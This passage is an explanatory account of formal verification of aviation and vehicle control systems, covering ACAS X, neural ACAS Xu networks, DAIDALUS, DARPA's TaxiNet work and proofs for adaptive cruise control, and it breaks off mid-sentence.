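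ACAS X cannot always prevent a near collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid one. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore set out to find the situations in which each ACAS X instruction is safe. The FAA paid for the work, and the group collaborated closely with the system's developers.

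Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, head-on, and closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g (about 8 ft/s²), the aircraft reaches that rate in just over three seconds. From then on, the height it has gained after t seconds is

25t − 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

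The climbing aircraft must gain more than 100 feet before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet. That takes about 5.6 seconds, during which the two aircraft get 4,450 feet closer, so the instruction is safe if they start more than about 4,950 feet apart. Climbing harder only increases the separation. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the aircraft must start 4,000 feet farther apart. The group's model was more cautious because it allowed for the pilot accelerating up or down during the delay.

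The group combined the aircraft's continuous motion with the step-by-step changes of instruction in a hybrid model. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a compact form of the theorem, which looks like this with "safe" standing for the formula that defines the safe region:

(init ∧ safe) → [((advisory; ?safe ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part before the arrow requires the aircraft to start in the safe region and the constants to meet a few sensible conditions. The square brackets contain a program that runs in rounds, and the star allows any number of them. In each round, the system either issues a new instruction, which must pass the test "?safe", or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the instruction, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no run of this program leads to a near collision.

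Jeannin and colleagues proved it with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They assumed that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and has no avoidance system.

### Comparing the theorem with the table

The theorem applies to any system that issues only safe instructions, so the group still had to check whether ACAS X does. The ACAS X table covers more than 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous instructions. The safe regions reduced each check to simple arithmetic. In a later version of the study, all the checks took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

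With a three-second reaction time, the table's instruction was outside the safe region at 15.2 billion points where another instruction would have been inside it, which the 2015 paper gives as 2.3% of the table. The other 97.7% includes points where no instruction was provably safe, so it isn't a safety rate. The 2.3% may also be too low. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports similar counts but explains that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion points at which no earlier instruction was in force, which would make the share nearly 8%.

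In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass in about 22 seconds. Without intervention, the first aircraft would then be about 1,000 feet above the second. But the table's instruction, "do not climb", creates a near collision. The first aircraft levels off after gaining 155 feet, and the second descends to within 70 feet of its height.

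The group traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve them. The developers had found a very similar case by simulation, so finding the problem didn't require the proof, although simulations can't try every entry in the table.

Most of the 15 billion disagreements were less serious. The original theorem assumed that a pilot might follow one instruction forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice. For the 2016 paper, the group proved a second theorem that allowed for a later correction. The number of disagreements fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's reaction time and how sharply the aircraft could accelerate. The higher figure is 0.14% of the table. The group turned these cases into test encounters for the developers.

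The comparison also covered only the points in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores of neighbouring points, so it can choose an instruction that isn't the best at any of them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. They had also discussed with the developers whether to build the safe regions into ACAS X as a run-time monitor that would replace unsafe instructions. It is unclear whether the monitor was built.

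### Neural networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu gives a drone one of five instructions: turn left or right, gently or sharply, or do nothing. Its lookup table took up more than two gigabytes, a problem for certified aircraft computers, which have little memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. It uses the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds to score each instruction, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

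A computer can check every entry in a table, but a neural network accepts any combination of inputs, which is too many to test. Even the 1.5 million simulated encounters that developers had used to test such systems couldn't show that every output was sensible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that could prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of inputs.

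Each network has 300 units, known as ReLUs, in six layers. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero otherwise (off). If we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method (unrelated to the Simplex design for run-time monitors), can determine whether any input leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, as in state explosion.

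Reluplex puts off choosing between on and off for as long as it can. A network with two units shows how. Its input is x and its output is y:

p = max(0, x)
q = max(0, −x)
y = p + q

Katz and colleagues use a network like this to ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs whatever is wrong:

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5.
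2. Since y = p + q, it raises p to 0.5.
3. Now p doesn't match max(0, x), because x is still zero. Reluplex raises x to 0.5.
4. The second unit gives q = max(0, −0.5) = 0, which is correct. Everything fits, so the answer is yes, for example with x = 0.5.

Reluplex didn't need to consider whether each unit was on or off. It may have to do so if the answer is no. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Reluplex searches for a violation, an input with y ≥ 1.5. Neither p nor q can exceed 1, but together they might reach 2, so these limits don't rule out a violation. Repairs don't help either. If p is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, x would have to be 1 and −0.5 at once. Reluplex therefore splits the problem on the first unit:

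- If the first unit is on, x is at least zero. Then −x is at most zero, so the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the first unit is off, x is at most zero. Then q = −x and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

In both cases y stays below 1.5, so the property holds. Checking every combination would have taken four cases, but Reluplex checked only two because each choice for the first unit determined the choice for the second.

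The same thing happens on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it, and each split narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex also traces it to the earlier choice that caused it and can abandon several splits at once. Even so, verifying such networks is NP-complete, so some will probably always take impractically long.

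### What Reluplex proved

The table shows some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked. Times are totals for all the networks with a result.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
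| If the intruder is directly ahead, the answer is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the answer is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last answer was "weak left", the answer is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |
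| If the vertical separation is large, the answer is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | none |

In 2017, Reluplex answered all eight of a set of simpler questions about the same networks, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best existing solver answered only three within its four-hour limits.

The 35 failures in the second row were harmless, because the specification had been too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided that this was acceptable. The failure in the fifth row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

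### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of these properties concerns a single output from one network. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how the drone moves and what the networks output a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

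They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible near collisions into small boxes according to position, speed, heading and previous instruction. The first attempt had 1,267,200 boxes.
2. For each box, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It rounded those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only the cases in which the networks really would have given the instruction that led to the box.
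4. It repeated this, second by second, until either no cases remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is the limit of the system's range.

If every trail ends before reaching the limit, the drone is safe, provided it also rounds its inputs in flight. If any trail reaches the limit, the program replays that encounter using the original networks without rounding.

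The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the drone also collided when the original networks controlled it. In one encounter, the drone was moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it when the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which changed the networks' input by 360 degrees even though both values represent the same direction.

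Bak and Tran could prove safety only under much narrower conditions. One proof was for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour), and few drones fly that fast. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Another proof took about a minute and fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. Both proofs apply only to the version with rounded inputs.

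Random simulation was much worse at finding the problem. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one in 14 batches of that size would contain any. Simulation also missed the collisions at the more extreme speeds.

The networks might still have prevented far more collisions than they caused. Developers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on this measure even if it causes some near collisions itself. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results don't show whether the original table has the same faults.

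### Network verification in 2026

Researchers have compared verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final tests, which makes it harder to tune a tool to them (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Thirteen tools took part in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

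The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower limits for each layer's values, and splits the problem when the limits are too loose. Like Reluplex, it avoids checking most of the possible cases. The largest network in the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000.

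This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the questions about VGG-16 are narrower. They concern small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, whereas Reluplex covered broad ranges of encounters. A network's inclusion in the benchmarks also means only that verification was attempted. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, remain difficult to verify. One benchmark is devoted to them, and its two networks have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

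Some benchmarks now include physical motion. One requires tools to show that a neural network keeps a small quadcopter stable, but it uses a second network in place of the quadcopter's real dynamics. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

Rounding is another difficulty. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds after each step, and the order of the steps can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a processor calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. A property that holds for the equations can therefore fail in the running program. The verification tool may make rounding errors too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checked regularly that the accumulated error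 was small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this didn't guarantee correct results.

The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample now overrules another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly, on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds. Bak and Tran avoided much of the difficulty by running the networks instead of reasoning about their equations.

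### DAIDALUS: proofs before the standard was settled

A drone's pilot can't look out of a cockpit window, so the drone needs instruments to help it stay clear of other aircraft. NASA's Langley Research Center developed algorithms for this called DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems). They predict whether two aircraft will come too close, show the remote pilot which manoeuvres would keep them apart, and set the urgency of alerts. NASA specified the algorithms in PVS, a proof assistant, and proved that they meet their specification.

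Regulators want drones to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, which needs a mathematical definition, and the group's proofs also helped to produce one. NASA researchers proposed properties that any good definition should have, and the expert panel working on the question accepted them as necessary. One was that if neither aircraft manoeuvres, they are too close for at most one continuous period.

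A reasonable definition can fail this requirement. Suppose two aircraft count as too close if they are within 4,000 feet of each other, or if the distance between them divided by the rate at which it is shrinking is less than 35 seconds. They fly straight, with a relative speed of 250 feet per second, and will pass 3,900 feet apart.

| Time before closest approach | Distance | Rate of shrinking | Distance ÷ rate | Too close? |
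|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 5,410 ft | 173 ft/s | 31 s | yes |
| 5 s | 4,095 ft | 76 ft/s | 54 s | no |
| 2 s | 3,932 ft | 32 ft/s | 124 s | yes |

An alert under this definition would stop and then start again even though neither aircraft had changed course. The properties that NASA's group verified in PVS helped the panel reject two of the three definitions it was considering, which is an unusually direct influence for formal methods. NASA's group could affect the specification before it was settled, whereas Jeannin and colleagues had to analyse a table that others had already optimised for operational needs.

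RTCA, the American body that develops aviation equipment standards, included DAIDALUS in an appendix to DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid equipment on drones. *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle) reports that RTCA's committee chose it as the reference implementation, a working example of what the standard requires. NASA's involvement in such committees probably helped. *Formal Methods in the Field Air* (Dutle, 2024) says that the Langley branch behind DAIDALUS has worked on more than 20 civil aviation standards and guidelines.

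The proofs have the usual gaps. They cover the algorithms as written in PVS, but the software that others can use is in Java and C++. Separate checks test whether this code behaves like the PVS version (Ferreira, dissertation, University of Brasília). The detection algorithm also assumes that neither aircraft will manoeuvre, and NASA later had to add a way to handle inaccurate sensors.

### What was certified and what flies

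According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the FAA approved ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, under equipment standard TSO-C219, and the International Civil Aviation Organization ratified it in November 2022. This doesn't mean that either body accepted a proof of safety. Jeannin and colleagues had analysed an earlier version of the table and found disagreements in it, and their main contribution was to help the developers improve the design.

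The agenda for a September 2020 joint meeting of RTCA and its European counterpart included approval of DO-386, a standard for ACAS Xu (RTCA, 2021). ACAS Xu has also flown in demonstrations on NASA's Ikhana drone.

Of the three efforts, only DAIDALUS had formally verified algorithms become part of a standard. This puts it close to a certified product, the fourth step on the five-step scale, but not quite there, because a reference implementation is an example for manufacturers, who still need approval for their own equipment. There seems to be no public count of drones that use DAIDALUS in routine service, or of airliners that carry ACAS Xa.

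Sources disagree about whether any aircraft uses the neural networks. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that onboard versions of ACAS X use them to compress the lookup tables. But Flight Safety Foundation quotes a description of the design in which the table itself is "pre-encoded and loaded into the avionics". Katz and colleagues call the networks an early prototype that developers were exploring as a possible replacement for the table, and Bak and Tran use the word "prototype" in their title. The Federation may have mistaken this research for the approved product.

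Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could make it easier to certify, because the network would then behave like a very large lookup table that engineers could check case by case. The aircraft would still need less memory, since it would carry only the network. But their analysis found collisions even with rounded inputs, so the prototype would have needed retraining, and perhaps a longer range, before it could pass.

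## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and the self-taxiing aircraft

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which dealt with vehicles that have learned components, ran into difficulty specifying what a proof should cover for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. TaxiNet's input is pixels, and nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a runway. The situations to cover are easier to specify for the ACAS Xu networks, which take only a few numbers as input, such as distances, angles and speeds. Researchers have analysed TaxiNet in several ways, but nobody has proved that it works on real images.

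### Continual assurance on land, in the air and under the sea

DARPA (2017) announced the programme in August of that year. Existing safety standards were written for machines that a person controlled and that stopped learning once they entered service. DARPA thought that comparing accident rates with those of human drivers would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation provided little information about rare disasters.

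The programme's goal was "continual assurance". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that developers would provisionally establish at design time that a system was safe and worked correctly, then keep monitoring and updating that judgement in operation as the system and its surroundings changed. DARPA wanted the results to be public tools that both defence and commercial companies could use.

The first phase lasted 18 months, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports progress on three platforms:

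- **Air.** The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the contractor SGT worked with Boeing on taxiing. In a live test, their software detected an obstacle and steered a small aircraft around it. It also stopped the aircraft when the camera's view was obscured.
- **Land.** HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, that used a learned component to tell ground from obstacles in laser scans. HRL had computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of its learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model.
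- **Undersea.** Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map.

DARPA writes that the air teams' tools could "provably" improve safety, but it states no theorem about the aircraft. The main benefits it reports for the undersea vehicle are savings in time and energy, which aren't evidence of safety. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, said the technologies still needed important work before anyone could deploy them. The second phase was meant to cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

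### How TaxiNet steers

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each picture, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is from straight ahead. A simple hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline:

□(offset ≤ 1.5 m)

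Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering law for a version that they studied at Stanford. (Their lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The law is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the offset in metres, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. If the aircraft is 3 metres to the right and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers about 2.2 degrees to the left. Once the aircraft has turned 5 degrees towards the line, the two terms cancel out and the wheel is straight. As the offset shrinks further, the heading term takes over and straightens the aircraft.

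The controller receives only the network's estimates of p and θ, not their true values. If the aircraft is 1 metre to the right of the centreline and the network estimates that it is 1 metre to the left, the control law steers it further to the right.

### The definition that is missing

An engineer might therefore want to prove that the network's estimate is always accurate, for example to within half a metre:

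for all images I, offsets p and headings θ: real(I, p, θ) ⇒ |estimate(I) − p| ≤ 0.5

Here real(I, p, θ) means that the camera could take image I when the aircraft has offset p and heading θ. This condition is hard to define, whereas the estimate is easy to define because a network is a long list of equations.

The definition would have to include the runway at noon and at dusk, in rain, with tyre marks and with the aircraft's own shadow across it, and exclude everything else. The Stanford version of TaxiNet uses images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey there are about 10^308 possible images, and nearly all look like noise. Dropping the condition would make the formula false for every possible network, because a single estimate can't be close to every offset at once.

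A program that could decide whether real(I, p, θ) holds would make the network unnecessary. It could try each offset and heading until it found one that matched the picture. Engineers train networks because they don't know how to write such a program.

Proving that small changes to an image's pixels barely affect the estimate isn't enough either. Katz and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't cover changes in lighting and skid marks, which may alter many pixels a great deal.

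### Searching simulated scenes for failures

Researchers can avoid defining real images by describing the scene and letting a simulator draw it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this with VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They described each scene by six parameters: the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, plus the cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The flight simulator X-Plane then produced the camera images while TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds.

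The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so the team relaxed the requirement to allow it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline, where it then had to stay for the rest of the run. VerifAI can guide a search for failures by scoring how close each run came to breaking the requirement, but the team hardly needed this. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway in 9%.

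Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had trained the network on, so they had to work out the causes of its failures themselves. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning and where another runway crossed and hid the markings. Its performance also varied erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they turned shadows off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They reran the failures with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run passed, so the controller was not at fault.

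They then trained new networks on the same number of images, drawn from a wider variety of scenes.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original training images | 55% | 9.1% |
| Randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last retrained network improved at the crossing but did worse than the others along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers added pictures of the crossing to an existing training set, and the success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

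These results are useful to a developer, and a shadow is a much more realistic cause of failure than a few altered pixels. But the method is still testing. Even if all 4,000 runs had passed, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,300 fails, and each run lasts half a minute. That figure would also apply only to the simulator's images and the researchers' chosen mix of weather and light. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and call TaxiNet a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

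### A proof about generated images

Katz and colleagues did obtain a proof, by replacing the camera with a second neural network:

1. They trained a generator on 10,000 simulator images. It takes an offset, a heading and two extra numbers, and draws a runway image. The extra numbers stand for whatever else can vary, such as where the painted dashes fall in the picture.
2. They joined the generator to the Stanford version of TaxiNet. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels, so existing verification tools can handle it.
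3. They divided all the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
4. From these limits they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach one step later, and repeated the calculation.

They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They also proved that, from most starting positions, it never crosses the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centreline. This second result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no time to turn.

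These results don't prove that the system meets Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. They also concern a far smaller network than Boeing's, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input. The generator was trained on simulated images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, without the variety of weather and daylight that had caused trouble in the Berkeley tests.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match the camera's. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated image, and most were close. But TaxiNet could still respond differently to an image just outside the generator's range, and the training images were also simulated.

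Better generators have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a generator whose extra numbers represent physical conditions such as lighting, so researchers can state which conditions a proof covers. With 50,000 parameters, it reproduced unseen taxiing images more accurately than the original Stanford generator did with 2.76 million. They ran their new verification method on a different task, in which a car must brake for an obstacle. They divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells and, using an older generator, proved the car safe in 6,536 and found failures in the rest. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors for images of 32 by 32 pixels. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a real camera.

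### Measured error rates in place of the camera

Another approach measures only how often the network is wrong, without analysing the images themselves. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran Boeing's network on 11,108 labelled images from the company. They sorted offsets into five bands and headings into three. The network chose the right band 62% of the time for offset and 70% for heading.

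They put the network's error rates into a model of the aircraft and controller. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, whose edge was 8 metres from the centreline, or turn by more than 35 degrees. The network's size doesn't matter to this calculation, because the model represents the network only by its error rates.

Errors can build up from one step to the next. According to the published rates, when the model aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers straight only 61% of the time. Wrong estimates make it turn right 27% of the time and left 12%. A right turn is usually harmless, because the next estimate corrects it. But if the network then estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing left, the controller turns right again and the aircraft passes the 35-degree limit. The chance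 of passing the limit within the first two steps is about 1%.

The researchers also added a guard that checks each image for patterns of network activity that tend to accompany large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and the network was more accurate on those, at 66% for offset and 76% for heading. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of consecutive failures. With a limit of ten, the model's estimated chance of giving up is about 3 in 100 million. That estimate is far too low if a shadow causes the failures, because the shadow will still be there in the next image.

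The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much this matters by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network judged heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the images gave 31%, about ten times too high for bright light and much too low for the dark. Using separate rates for bright and dark images fixes this problem, but someone still has to think of every condition that matters and collect images of it.

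### Working out which mistakes are harmless

Engineers can also calculate how accurate the network needs to be instead of assuming how accurate it is. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that examines the controller and the aircraft's motion to find every sequence of the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

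Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The network places offset and heading in one of three bands each, so it has nine possible outputs. Three are acceptable because they make the controller turn left: right of the line and pointing right, right of the line and pointing straight, and on the line and pointing right. Only the first of these is correct. The other six outputs could lead to an error.

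The calculation is manageable even with finer bands. When the offset was divided into 101 bands, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the program took 82 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states.

If the network always satisfies the assumption, the model aircraft is safe, with no probabilities involved. But proving that it does would again require a description of all real images, which the researchers call infeasible. They suggest checking the assumption with a run-time monitor. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it can check only the network's estimates. This works in the model, where an aircraft that starts straight and keeps its wheel straight never drifts, but a real aircraft might drift in a crosswind.

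The work did have one practical use. Boeing took the lists of acceptable estimates and used them to help write requirements for its network.

### The Collins monitor

Collins Aerospace chose not to rely on the network for safety. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Simplex-style design with several independent ways of estimating the aircraft's offset. The preferred one adds up the movements measured by GPS. If GPS fails or becomes less accurate, the system uses a conventional vision program that detects the centreline's edges and pattern. If both fail, it uses inertial sensors, starting from the last good position.

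The system predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids needless stops on a runway. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training images, to decide when the aircraft can speed up again.

Collins checked the architecture with AGREE, the contract checker from HACMS. It also used formal specifications to generate two critical parts, with proofs of correctness. These parts choose between the estimates and give the orders. To test the design, the team trained a bad network using only morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

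DARPA lists Collins among the teams whose tools Boeing tested in a simulator and on its small aircraft. It is unclear which of the runs Cofer presents took place on the aircraft.

This was probably the most practical of the TaxiNet projects, because engineers can state a GPS error in metres but can't do the same for a strange shadow. But the proofs cover the logic that chooses between estimates, not the accuracy of the estimates. If GPS is accurate enough to check the camera, it may also be accurate enough to steer by. Where GPS is poor, the monitor has to depend on vision too. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network they watch.

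### After the programme

In the second phase, the Collins team moved on to collision avoidance in the air. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with two Boeing aircraft in which a monitor compared a neural network's avoidance plan with a backup planner's. The team also used a network verifier to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it sometimes fails to turn away from an oncoming one.

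The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still listed the programme, under a new project lead, in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). By May 2023 Cofer was presenting a newer DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, as a next step. The newer programme combines neural networks with explicit reasoning rules.

DARPA got the public tools it wanted. VerifAI is freely available, and the programme set up a website for its tools. TaxiNet has become a standard test problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 network verification competition that joins the Stanford generator and controller. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the same taxiing task with a newly trained network. All of this is still research. The programme's taxiing work publicly reached the second step of the five-step scale, a demonstration on a real aircraft.

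This work may have more influence through regulation. In April 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study of how formal methods could help certify machine learning. The study used the example of a network that predicts how long a piece of equipment will last, not one that uses a camera. Cofer recommended starting with networks whose failure would do little harm, or whose inputs are a few well-defined numbers, and expected vision to remain difficult wherever regulators demand the highest assurance.

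Boeing has continued to work on automatic taxiing. Boeing (2025) reports that its Cessna Caravan taxied at a NASA airfield in California while the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Engineers in a trailer sent the aircraft digital versions of air traffic control's instructions. Warwick links the tests to Boeing's joint project with EASA on how to regulate such systems (*Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). According to Boeing, the system in that project uses machine learning to recognise objects and markings, and a separate control system to steer and brake.

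This resembles TaxiNet, and the Stanford researchers had also modelled a Cessna Caravan. Some knowledge may well have carried over within the company, especially about requirements. But there is no public evidence that the 2025 trials used the DARPA programme's tools, and Boeing's announcements mention neither the programme nor formal verification. Boeing compares the system to an autopilot, with pilots constantly watching the aircraft and its surroundings. It says it may later test the technology on a commercial jetliner.

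## Self-driving cars: deployment without formal proof

Boeing's taxiing aircraft still needs pilots to supervise it, but thousands of cars now carry passengers on American streets without a driver. Years before these services became common, researchers had proved that simplified models of self-driving cars would never collide. The companies that run the services instead publish evidence from simulation, road miles and crash statistics.

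### A proof about every car on a motorway

In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) modelled a motorway where every car uses adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the car ahead. They proved that cars in this model will not collide, however many cars and lanes there are.

They began with two cars. Emergency brakes vary, so let b be the weakest braking that any car might achieve and B the strongest. If the follower is at position x with speed v, and the leader is at position y with speed w, the follower is safe when

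x + v² / 2b < y + w² / 2B

The left side is where the follower would stop with the weakest brakes, and the right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest. The follower may accelerate only if this condition will still hold at the next sensor update, whatever the leader does in the meantime. Otherwise it must brake.

The group then extended the proof to a whole lane. Each car only has to track the car directly ahead, because a car that can stop behind its leader can also stop behind every car further ahead. Lane changes are harder because, if cars had to make room for merging ones, a car between two merging cars might have to speed up and slow down at once. In the model, a car may therefore enter a lane only where it already has a safe gap in front and behind.

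The theorem assumes straight lanes, brakes that act instantly, and accurate, regular information about the car ahead. It also assumes that every car follows the controller's rules, so it does not apply to motorways with human drivers. Loos and colleagues published a simulation of the controller, but there is no public evidence that anyone put it in a car.

### Checking each manoeuvre during the drive

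Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich took an approach that can cope with human drivers. His software doesn't prove anything about traffic in general. It checks the car's next few seconds, many times a minute, in whatever situation the car is in:

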